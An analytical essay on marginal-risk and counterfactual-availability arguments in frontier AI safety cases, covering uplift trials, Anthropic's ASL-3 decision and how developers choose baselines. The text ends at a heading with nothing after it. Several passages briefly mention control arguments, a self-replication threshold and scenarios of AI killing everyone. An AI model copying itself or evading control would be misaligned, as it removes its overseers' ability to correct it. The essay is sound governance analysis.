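# Marginal uplift and counterfactual availability: safety arguments made after a developer can no longer say its model is incapable

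## From "the model cannot do this" to "the model adds little"

In AI safety, a marginal-risk argument defends the release of an AI model on the ground that the model adds little to a danger that exists without it. Developers of the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at first relied on a simpler argument, that their models could not do the dangerous thing at all. This usually meant helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into important computer systems. As models improved, that argument became harder to make, and developers partly replaced it with a comparison to what people can already get elsewhere.

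The vocabulary is easiest to learn from an example unrelated to computers. Suppose thieves in a town rob garden sheds by sawing through the padlocks. A thief can saw through one padlock an hour, but could cut through ten with bolt cutters. While no shop in the town sells bolt cutters, thieves rob 20 sheds a year. When a hardware shop starts selling them, the number rises to 50. When a second shop across the road starts selling them too, it rises to 52.

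Absolute risk is the total risk, here 52 robberies a year. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the thing in question and the risk under a stated baseline. If the baseline is the town just before each shop opened, the first shop added 30 robberies a year and the second added 2. Uplift is the improvement in one person's performance at the task. Bolt cutters from the second shop give a tenfold uplift to a thief who has only a hacksaw, and none to a thief who already has a pair from the first shop. The second shop's owner appeals to counterfactual availability when he says that a thief he turned away would buy the same tool from the other shop. His claim is about what thieves would do as well as what the other shop stocks. He can be right that he adds only two robberies a year even though the town now has 52.

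If R(B) is the risk under baseline B and R(B + M) is the risk once model M joins it, the marginal risk of M is R(B + M) − R(B), which can be close to zero even when both terms are large. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that this comparison has a great practical advantage because it can be informative even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so nobody has the data to estimate either term well on its own.

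### Safety cases and the inability argument

In dangerous industries, a developer defends a system before putting it to use in a document called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised case, backed by evidence, for believing that the system is "safe enough" in the particular setting where people will use it. The system counts as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and the method has since spread to aerospace, cars and healthcare.

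Buhl and colleagues' sketch for an AI system defines "safe enough" with an absolute figure. Risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least a thousand people reaches one in ten million. No evaluation of an AI model comes near that precision. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a purely qualitative objective, "no unacceptable cyber risk", because a number would suggest a rigour that the field did not have.

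In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the arguments that such a document could contain into four kinds, which they illustrated with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet (inability), because the robber is in jail (control), because the robber is free and able to steal but does not (trustworthiness), or because the head of a competent security firm says it is safe (deference). For an AI model, control means safeguards such as monitoring, and deference means relying on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four in roughly this order as their systems grew more powerful.

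An inability argument has to hold even with every restriction removed, as if the developer had published the model for anyone to run and modify. Goemans and colleagues worked through an example for cyberattacks. The developer starts from the easiest route to serious harm, for instance a person without technical expertise who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer picks proxy tasks, here exercises in which the solver must break into a practice system and recover a hidden string of characters. Evaluators then try hard to improve the model's performance with better prompts, extra tools and additional training on worked examples. If it still fails, the developer infers that the model cannot help with the real attack or with more demanding ones.

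Each step can go wrong. The exercises may not resemble real attacks, and evaluators under commercial pressure have a reason to choose tasks the model does badly. A real attacker may also find a way of using the model that the testers missed, so Clymer and colleagues want a margin of safety, with the model also failing much easier versions of the task. Feakins and colleagues make a more basic objection, that the AI safety cases written so far rest on testing a finished product. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the case for its safety.

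For a weak enough model, though, the argument is very good. Nobody has to trust a safeguard or guess users' motives to conclude that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues judged that inability arguments can give strong confidence but extend poorly to more powerful systems. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities on the testers' list. Control arguments may only delay the problem. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that they too depend on the system's abilities being limited, because the developer must show that its human testers tried attacks at least as good as the system's own.

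The people who wrote down the inability argument expected it to expire. As late as April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributed the company's confidence in releasing its models to the models' limitations, and warned in the same paragraph that systems able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm were close.

### What a high test score takes away

Failure on an easy proxy test is decent evidence that the harder real task is beyond the model. If the model passes, the developer loses that evidence of safety and can no longer argue that the model cannot do the hard task because it fails the easy one. But a pass is not evidence of danger in the same way. It does not show that the model could bring a novice through the real task, which takes materials, laboratory skill and persistence that no written test measures.

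Anthropic reached that position in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The third of the company's AI Safety Levels, ASL-3, sets out protections for models that could significantly assist people with a basic scientific education in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" and adopted it as a precaution while it continued to evaluate whether the model met the threshold for that standard.

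Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 show how a developer can lose the grounds for claiming that its model is incapable. The technical report describes two long virology tasks on which a score under 50% would rule the danger out and a score over 80% would rule it in. The model scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. A multiple-choice virology test was no longer informative because even the company's previous model beat the human experts' average. In a third test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. Anthropic put the uplift at 2.53 times. Its analysis had treated anything up to 2.8 as acceptable, so on a literal reading the model passed. The company judged the result too close to the line to rule ASL-3 out.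 That seems right, because with groups that small and a spread of 13 percentage points around each average, it would be hard to distinguish 2.53 from 2.8.

Anthropic answered with a control argument. It added classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch conversations and block a narrow range of weapons-related help, and tightened security against theft of the model. A developer that can no longer argue its model is incapable can make a control argument like this one, or try to show that the model is trustworthy. It can also argue that the model adds little, which is not among the four kinds of argument in Clymer and colleagues' scheme. Those four all concern whether the developer's own system would cause harm, while a marginal-risk argument requires facts about the rest of the world, such as what else an attacker could use and how well it would work.

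### The comparison inside "cannot"

However, the threshold that a model was supposed to stay under had been defined by comparison since the first company policies, so developers did not simply trade an absolute claim for a relative one. The 2.53 in Anthropic's trial, for example, is a ratio to a group with internet access.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) defined the misuse half of ASL-3 as a substantial increase in the risk of deliberate catastrophe over the risk that already comes from sources like search engines and textbooks. Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated a model "low" for weapons risk if its information was about as useful as textbooks and search engines. Under the 2025 version, the test is whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" beyond the tools of 2021. Goemans and colleagues use "inability"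 in their paper's title, but they phrase the claim under test as "cannot uplift" and calibrate it by how people would do with internet search alone. Clymer and colleagues build a comparison into the word "cause" by saying that a system causes a catastrophe only if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without it. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 review by a policy institute, remarked that Anthropic's thresholds sometimes defined risk in relative rather than absolute terms.

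It is reasonable to measure what a model adds, because a library also contains information that would help a poisoner, and a threshold that didn't account for this would rule out every model trained on a chemistry textbook. When Anthropic activated its new safeguards, it said that they targeted help "additive to what is already possible without large language models", and it did not promise to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula of a nerve agent. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) says that a model's usefulness should be compared with that of the most easily accessible alternative, which the company took to be the internet.

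Some thresholds measured what a model could do without comparing it to existing tools such as search engines. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, also placed a model in ASL-3 if it succeeded on half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. For weapons, though, saying that a model was incapable mostly meant that it could not help an attacker much more than the internet could.

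Part of the later shift is therefore a change of baseline. When models were compared with search engines and textbooks, a small difference meant that advanced AI had added little to the danger. Once the baseline includes other companies' AI models, a small difference means only that this model adds little to the danger from the others, and AI as a whole may still have raised the risk a great deal. Anthropic addressed this problem in a 2023 footnote. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, because the fact that they pose a danger "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

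The developer also changes what it asserts. When it makes an inability claim, even a comparative one, it asserts that its model is not much help. When it compares its model with other AI systems, it can concede that the model helps a great deal and accept every high test score, because its argument now depends on someone else's model being about as helpful, which it cannot establish by testing its own.

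### From open weights to company policy

The phrase "marginal risk" became prominent in AI policy through a dispute in 2023 and 2024 about open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them and nobody can recall them. Critics worried about misuse that no company could monitor. A policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others, as summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), asked people to consider instead the risk of open models relative to closed models or existing technologies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a framework for assessing marginal risk, and concluded that existing research was insufficient to characterise it.

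In that setting, the comparison required people who wanted to restrict open models to show that the harm would not happen anyway. Insufficient evidence is a reasonable objection to a proposed restriction, but it does not help a developer making a safety case, because the developer has the burden of proof and must show that the marginal risk is low.

Companies then adopted the idea in their own rules, but for a different purpose. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025, and found that at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) refer explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic broadened a narrow emergency exception in October 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their versions in February 2025. OpenAI followed in April with a section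 headed "Marginal risk", which sets conditions under which it could lower its safeguard requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

Other industries also use marginal risk, but seldom in this way. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Some biosecurity researchers reason that one more laboratory working on a virus adds little risk if several already work on it, but these researchers are under strict government oversight. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

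## The premises of a marginal-risk argument

Set out in full, the argument that a model adds too little risk to matter has four premises.

1. Without the model M, the yearly risk of some harm is R(B), where B is a stated baseline.
2. Releasing M raises that risk by at most d, so R(B + M) − R(B) ≤ d.
3. An increase of d is small enough to tolerate.
4. The developer may take the baseline as given and answer only for the increase.

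Therefore, the developer may release M.

The first two premises are factual claims that evidence could in principle settle. The other two are judgements about what people should have to put up with, and testing the model doesn't help decide them.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that those making comparative claims, as marginal-risk arguments do, frequently do not establish whether the baseline system is itself safe or set a numerical limit on how much worse the new one may be. Its template requires the developer to name a comparator, justify the choice, fix a margin δ, and show with a stated level of statistical confidence that the new system is worse by no more than δ. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, because a small study can easily miss a large difference.

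Lee and colleagues applied the template to a government pilot in which an AI model replaced one of the two people who score bids for public contracts. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so they compared the human-AI pair with a pair of humans. The fourth premise was easy to satisfy because procurement rules already accepted the two-human process. It is much less clear who has accepted the level of risk from the AI models now on the market.

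Some company thresholds don't state a baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three developers' cyberattack thresholds. Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. OpenAI's two thresholds describe what a model can do but state no baseline, and Anthropic no longer has a cyber threshold.

### Four factors

If R stands for the expected harm per year, it breaks down into four factors:

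R = N × A × P × H

Here N is the number of people or groups who try to cause the harm, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm from a success. The marginal risk is then a difference between two products, with the subscript 1 for the world with the model and 0 for the baseline:

ΔR = (N₁ × A₁ × P₁ × H₁) − (N₀ × A₀ × P₀ × H₀)

Because the factors multiply, a model that raised each of the four by a fifth would roughly double the expected harm (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Researchers measure only P when they give everyone the same task and compare how many finish it. They would see the one-fifth increase in P but miss the people who would never have tried without the model.

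*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated all four factors for nine kinds of cyberattack, with a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI. The AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine, and no single factor explained the increase across the scenarios. The estimates are uncertain, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. When they asked nine security experts about one of the scenarios, the experts' estimates of uplift varied much more for the three factors that a laboratory trial leaves out (the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage) than for the probabilities.

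Most serious attacks take several steps, all of which have to work, so Anterola and colleagues calculate P by multiplying the chances of the steps together, each conditional on the success of the steps before it. If an attack has three steps with chances of 90%, 90% and 1%, its overall chance of success is 0.81%. A model that makes the first step certain raises the total only to 0.9%, while a model that raises the last step from 1% to 10% raises the total to 8.1%. A developer could therefore show truthfully that its model adds almost nothing to the risk despite helping greatly with most of an attack, or that it multiplies the risk by ten while helping with only one step.

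The "world with the model" also has to include how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm from a model by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for access through a public interface. The factor is lower if the developer vets its users. It can be higher than 1 for open weights, because users can copy the model, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools. The paper's values are illustrative guesses, but it follows from this method that a model has a separate marginal risk for each way of releasing it.

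### Three claims that sound alike

A developer can defend the second premise, that its model raises the risk only slightly, with any of three claims:

- (a) The model gives little uplift over non-AI resources, such as search engines and textbooks.
- (b) An equivalent model is already available.
- (c) A safeguard on this model would prevent little harm, because an unprotected equivalent exists.

The first premise is about the model and the library. A developer can support it by running a trial like Anthropic's weapons-planning exercise. The developer also needs some reason to think that the model would not lead many more people to try.

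To support claim (b), the developer has to run the same tests on both models, in the condition in which an attacker would get them, and show that they are about equally useful for the harm in question. It doesn't need to compare them with the internet. The claim is easiest to check when the other model has open weights, since anyone can run the tests.

Claim (c) is about people, so it needs evidence of what attackers would do if this model refused them, which no test of either model can supply. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes a model of uplift for judging what safeguards achieve, but describes it as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

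Premise (c) does not follow from (b). Suppose 100 people a year ask a new model for help with an attack, and an equally capable model with no safeguards is already on the internet. If the new model refuses all 100 and 70 of them go to the other one, the safeguard has stopped 30 people from getting help, even though an equivalent was available. The second hardware shop, with its two extra robberies a year, was a milder case of the same effect. How many people switch depends on things like whether they know about the other model and how hard it is to use. Using both models together may also work better than using either alone.

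Company policies differ on whether (c) follows from (b). In the policy in force in October 2025, quoted by Williams and colleagues, Anthropic inferred (c) directly from (b). It concluded that if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI also acknowledged in its policy that a rival's release could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". But it could weaken a safeguard only if it separately assessed that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, so (c) needed its own evidence.

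Conversely, (a) can be false while (b) and (c) are true, and this case matters most for advanced models. It arises when a model gives a great deal of uplift over a search engine, but a free and well-known model gives just as much.

### The Kapoor and Bommasani framework

The best-known procedure for checking such claims comes from the dispute over open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues adapted it from threat modelling in computer security and divided it into six steps. They applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse. One was a 2023 paper by Hazell, which showed that language models can write spear-phishing emails (fraudulent emails tailored to the victim) cheaply and in bulk.

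The first step is to identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Hazell did this well, describing low-skilled scammers who leave the writing to a model. The second step is to describe the existing risk without open models. Hazell gave examples of successful scams but did not estimate how much damage scams already do. The third step is to describe existing defences, such as email providers' filters and operating systems' warnings about malicious software. Hazell did not analyse how well these work.

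The fourth step is to give evidence of marginal risk, which for phishing would mean evidence that the model's emails get past those defences. A filter that catches a scammer's email may catch it whoever wrote it. Hazell had no such evidence. The fifth step is to ask how easily people could build new defences against the remaining risk. Hazell discussed some but didn't establish whether anyone needed them. The last step is to set out uncertainties and assumptions. Hazell didn't examine the paper's assumptions, such as that existing defences would fail.

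Six of the seven studies were incomplete. Four had no evidence of marginal risk and two had partial evidence. The seventh, a study by Thiel and colleagues of computer-generated child sexual abuse material, satisfied every step. It measured how common such images already were on the forums it examined (less than 1% of the material), traced most of them to a family of open image models, and explained why existing defences such as watermarks would not work well. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it doesn't show on its own that open models increase the risk.

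Kapoor and colleagues' main cautionary example was an October 2023 study by Gopal and colleagues at MIT, which examined whether open models could help someone obtain a pandemic virus. The study recommended preventing the spread of model weights, but it didn't compare the models' answers with what people could find online. Kapoor and colleagues report that later studies by RAND and OpenAI did make this comparison, and that participants with a language model were not significantly better at finding the information than those with only the internet. These results weaken the evidence for the MIT recommendation, but they don't establish that the difference was below any particular margin.

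Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two risks themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the new ones too, and they knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded with an open model. The closed ChatGPT and the open Llama 2 also both found the same flaw in a sample of code. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Such images were already common, and one automated service had produced more than 100,000 of them. But open models let people with no skill produce images of a specific person on an ordinary laptop or phone, and users could easily get around any safeguard. In terms of the four factors, the tools multiplied the number of people able to make such images. A high existing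 risk therefore does not show that the marginal risk is low.

The cyber verdict dates from February 2024 and shouldn't be applied to current models. It rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. The increases that Murray and colleagues estimated in late 2025 make that assumption look doubtful, though they don't directly refute it, because they covered whole attacks and compared AI of every kind with no AI. Kapoor and colleagues had themselves warned that a low marginal risk today does not prove the risk will be low later.

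They also admitted that the framework covers only risks that someone has already thought of, and that it gives no way of weighing the marginal risk of a release against its benefits. A developer therefore can't decide whether to go ahead using the framework alone.

### The case for comparing

The best reason to care about marginal risk is that a developer's decision to release a model can change only the risk that depends on that decision. If the chance of a catastrophe is the same whether or not the developer releases the model, withholding it protects nobody and deprives people of its benefits, even if the developer finds the existing risk appalling.

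Restrictions that prevent no harm still have drawbacks. Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers need open weights for several kinds of safety research, and that firms with sensitive data can run an open model on their own machines without sending the data to anyone. Some proposed laws would make developers responsible for what others do with their models. An open developer could hardly comply, because it can't see how people use its models. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* similarly warns that overly cautious tests risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit. Useless restrictions also take effort that might have gone to more useful measures. For the sexual images, Kapoor and colleagues thought it infeasible to stop the spread of general image models, but feasible to crack down on versions tailored for abuse and on the sites that distribute the results.

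Comparing a model with existing tools also helps to decide which dangers deserve special rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, recommends such rules for severe harms where a model does more than offer "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

Then there is the difficulty of estimating the absolute probability of a rare catastrophe. The four factors show how much a comparison helps with this. If the model changes only the chance of success, then N, A and H are the same in both worlds and cancel out of the ratio:

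R(B + M) / R(B) = P₁ / P₀

A trial can estimate the ratio of success rates with and without the model even if nobody has any idea how many terrorists there are. If people with the model succeed 10% more often, the risk is 10% higher, whatever it was to begin with.

However, the ratio is not the marginal risk. Converting "10% higher" into percentage points requires the baseline risk, which was the number that was too hard to estimate. A 10% increase is negligible if the yearly risk is one in a million, but disastrous if it is one in ten. A developer can avoid this problem by stating its tolerance as a ratio too, but the same rule then allows a larger absolute increase when the baseline risk is higher. The argument from ignorance is a good argument for measuring uplift, but it gives much less support to the third premise, that the increase is small enough to tolerate.

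### One model against two baselines

The choice of baseline can change whether a model is judged acceptable, even when everyone agrees about the risks. Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack would be 0.3% without AI, is 1.0% with the models already released, and would be 1.1% if a new model were added. The developer tolerates an increase of up to 0.2 percentage points. The new model is acceptable if the baseline is the models already released, since it adds 0.1 points, but not if the baseline is a world without AI, since the increase is then 0.8 points.

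| Baseline | Risk under the baseline | Risk with the new model | Increase | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models already released | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.1 points | Pass |
| No AI | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.8 points | Fail |

Both rows are correct. The first gives the effect of releasing the new model, since holding it back would leave the risk at 1.0%. The second gives the effect of AI as a whole, and 0.7 of its 0.8 points come from models that were released earlier. It would be unfair to blame the new model for those 0.7 points, but it would also be odd to call the situation tolerable when AI has already added more than three times the developer's own limit of 0.2 points.

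A trial that compares people who have the new model with people who have only the internet corresponds to neither row. It provides evidence about what would happen if the new model were the only one in the world. The risk might then be, say, 0.9%, an increase of 0.6 points, which also fails. A claim that a model passed a marginal-risk assessment therefore means very little until the developer says what it compared the model with.

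The pass in the first row doesn't show that a yearly risk of 1.1% is acceptable. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 10.5%. A commenter on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* made the same point with larger invented numbers. In that example, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first to succeed has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. The total risk is about 89%, but the third developer adds less than 3 percentage points.

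To conclude that the total is acceptable, a developer would also need a premise stating the highest total risk people should have to bear, and evidence that R(B + M) is below it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most mature safety-critical industries judge systems against acceptance criteria set in advance, with a stable baseline. AI developers mostly have no such figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored almost every company below 10% on defining its risk tolerance, and Meta scored highest at 22%. No company had expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, so even a developer that knew the total risk would have had no published limit to compare it with.

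## Choosing what the model is compared with

A developer that wants to show how little its model adds can compare it with people working unaided, people with a search engine, AI models from a past year, its previous model, a competitor's closed model, or the best open-weight model. These comparisons measure different things, and outsiders can check some far more easily than others.

### People and search engines

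Evaluators use "human baseline" for two comparisons. They may give the model and a group of people the same task and see which does better. Or they may give the model to some people and see how much better those people do than others working from memory.

OpenAI compares models directly with people when it assesses the risk of losing control of a model. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, puts a model in the second of three tiers if, among other things, its impact is "broadly equivalent to an expert human" on long and complex tasks. Comparing the model with a person makes sense here because the danger comes from what the model does by itself.

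For weapons, the same comparison can overstate or understate the risk. A model that matches an expert on paper may be of little use in a laboratory. But a model that is only as good as an expert may still add a great deal of risk, because there are few experts and most would refuse to help a terrorist, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once.

Comparing people who have the model with people who have no tools overstates what the model adds, because the measured difference includes everything they could have found in a textbook. The results stay valid for a long time, though, since people without tools are about as capable this year as they were five years ago.

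A search engine is a better stand-in for what an attacker would have without AI, and developers have used it since their first policies. But this baseline leaves out the chance that someone will notice the attacker. The search company or the police may notice someone who searches for a nerve agent recipe. If a model gives the same person the same recipe and nobody monitors the conversation, the information is no more available than before, but the risk is higher. If the developer monitors conversations closely, the risk may be lower.

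Outside researchers can run this kind of trial on an open-weight model without anyone's permission. For a closed model, they need the developer to provide a version with its safeguards removed, because otherwise the trial would mostly measure how often the model refuses.

A search baseline also changes over time unless someone fixes its date. OpenAI puts a model in its lowest tier for weapons if it has "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", and in its lowest tier for cyberattacks if its help is "equivalent to publicly available resources". Neither description specifies a date. Search engines now show AI-written answers, and a model that anyone can download is arguably a publicly available resource. Read literally, both tiers will cover more capable models as AI improves. OpenAI's examples, such as publicly documented ways of attacking software, suggest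 that the company had ordinary documents in mind.

### The AI models of a past year

A developer can instead compare its model with the AI that existed at a fixed date, which shows the uplift from AI developed since then. OpenAI has made this comparison with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the best AI models of 2023 for one of its weapons thresholds.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and its more capable successor, GPT-4, in March 2023. Anthropic's baseline includes both models, but OpenAI's, set two years earlier, includes neither. A model exactly as useful as GPT-4 could therefore count as a real help under OpenAI's baseline and as no help under Anthropic's. The choice of year probably makes little difference for today's best models, which are far ahead of anything from 2023.

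If the comparison date is fixed, a rival's release next month can't change the result. But eventually every new model gives much more help than the models of 2023 did, so the comparison produces the same result for all of them. A developer can still use it to establish that it needs safeguards, but not to judge whether its newest model is much more dangerous than its last.

A comparison with 2023 also becomes harder to check over time. Anyone with a copy can still run an open-weight model from that year, such as Llama 2, but a closed model becomes unavailable when its owner stops running it. A volunteer who has used newer models for three years brings what they learned from those models into a trial that is supposed to recreate 2023.

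### Models already released

A developer can most easily compare a new model with its own previous one, because it has both and can remove the safeguards from each. Williams and colleagues give the example of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. Outsiders can make this kind of comparison only if the developer cooperates.

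If the new model is no more capable than the old one, the developer can reasonably reuse much of its earlier safety work. But the comparison doesn't show that the old model was safe. A developer that always compares with its last release can also make many small increases in capability without ever having to report a large one.

Anthropic uses this kind of comparison to decide when to publish a new risk analysis outside its regular schedule. It does so if it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose weapons, misalignment or automated-research risks it has already analysed publicly. Several small capability gains can therefore together trigger a new analysis, unless the company has published one after each gain.

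Comparing the model with a competitor's closed model is meant to show whether someone the developer turned away could get similar help from another company. This is the hardest of the six comparisons to check, because the developer can use the competitor's product as a customer but can't switch off its safeguards. A refusal may therefore hide an ability the competitor's model has.

Williams and colleagues describe several other problems. A developer could rely on what the competitor has published, but companies use different tests and sometimes exaggerate their models' performance. They also keep some safeguards confidential, and two companies can get equally good protection from techniques that look different. Developers find it hard to assess even their own models, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. Companies have occasionally collaborated on evaluations, which could help.

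A developer under commercial pressure has a reason to overestimate a competitor's model or underestimate the competitor's safeguards, because either error makes the developer's own safeguards seem less necessary than they are. Even a correct comparison can be out of date the next day if the competitor adds a safeguard or withdraws the model.

The best open-weight model has none of these problems, because anyone can test it and the help it gives today will still be available next year. Of the baselines that change as AI improves, it is the best supported by evidence.

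However, comparing a model with the help already available doesn't show whether that help should have become available. The baseline rises whenever any developer publishes a stronger model, however carelessly. The Frontier Model Forum warns that irresponsible actors could shift the baseline for everyone in this way. A developer could also raise its own baseline by publishing the weights of one model and then comparing its next model with that one.

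### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) sorts all of these baselines into two groups. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, and a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The name "pre-AI" is a little loose, because Alaga and Chen's example is a world with 2023 technology.

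Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used. The wording of the policies supports this finding. The table combines quotations that Williams and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum collected in 2025 with the newer documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Company and purpose | What the company compares its model with | Do other companies' current models count? |
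|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, help with known weapons | Tools available in 2021 | No |
| Anthropic, help with novel weapons | The best AI models as of 2023 | No |
| Amazon, weapons and cyberattacks | Publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search | Unclear |
| Microsoft, all tracked capabilities | Available tools and information, including current open-weight models | Yes, if their weights are open |
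| Meta, catastrophic outcomes | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, security against theft | Publicly available models with weaker security | Yes |

Amazon's policy doesn't make clear whether a chatbot counts as an "existing tool". If it does, Amazon uses a post-AI baseline and could release a model that gives a lot of help with a weapon, as long as another company's chatbot gives just as much. If it doesn't, the same model would be over the threshold.

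Meta's wording is clearer but has an odd consequence. Its critical threshold applies only if the harm would not occur "without this particular model". Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day, and either model would be enough for a terrorist group to build a weapon. Neither model meets the threshold, because the group could have used the other one, even though the attack was impossible the day before. Both would meet it under a pre-AI baseline.

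In 2025, Google DeepMind changed which models it compares its own with. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the policy in force that June allowed the company to adjust its security levels if a model was no more capable than widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September version, which Williams and colleagues quote, refers instead to publicly available models with weaker security. The new wording therefore allows a model that has contributed to a disaster to serve as the baseline, which the old wording ruled out.

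In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reported that developers still used a variety of baselines. It contrasted this with the traditional distinction between inherent risk, before any safeguards, and residual risk, after them. Both are absolute quantities, so neither changes when the model is compared with a competitor's.

Alaga and Chen worry that with post-AI baselines, each model may look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which kind of baseline they use, publish more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it is unacceptably high. It is hard to see a good reason to refuse the first recommendation, which takes little effort because a developer that has run a comparison should already know which baseline it used.

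### Static standards and marginal assessment

In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described much the same choice, between "static historical standards" and "marginal risk assessments". Under a static standard, a developer sets its risk threshold at some point in time, such as 2023, and never adjusts it.

The Forum says static standards are consistent and give everyone a clear benchmark. But it also says they could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that developers might be unable to keep to them without industry-wide or international standards. It adds that static standards don't account for how threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI.

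Marginal assessment lets a developer respond to such changes. The Forum objects that irresponsible actors can shift the baseline, and that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one, which it calls "risk creep".

Two of the three objections to static standards are about disadvantages for the developer. They may be good reasons for a company not to adopt such a standard on its own, but they don't show that the standard gives a wrong answer about the risk. If anything, they support requiring every developer to adopt the same standard.

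The objection about changing threats does concern accuracy, but it applies to only one of the two things people mean by a 2023 baseline. They may mean the level of risk that existed in 2023, or today's world with only the AI of 2023 in it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack was 0.3% in 2023. A new vaccine would have since cut that to 0.1% if AI had not improved, but AI did improve, and the chance is now 0.25%. Compared with the actual risk in 2023, today's risk is 0.05 percentage points lower. Compared with the risk in a world with the vaccine but only 2023's AI, it is 0.15 points higher, so newer AI has cancelled three-quarters of the vaccine's benefit.

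If a new vaccine had offset the risk added by newer AI, a developer that compared today's risk with the risk in 2023 would conclude that nothing had gone wrong. If cheaper laboratory equipment had raised the risk instead, the developer would blame AI for an increase that AI didn't cause. Comparing today's world with the same world minus newer AI avoids both mistakes, because the vaccine and the equipment are on both sides of the comparison. This comparison is harder to make, since nobody can observe a present in which AI stopped improving in 2023.

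The Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to check. This would keep any one developer's standards from falling below the rest, but the baseline itself could still fall if "current" means whatever the industry is doing at the time. The commitment would work better if it specified the baseline's date.

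### Anthropic's baseline since 2023

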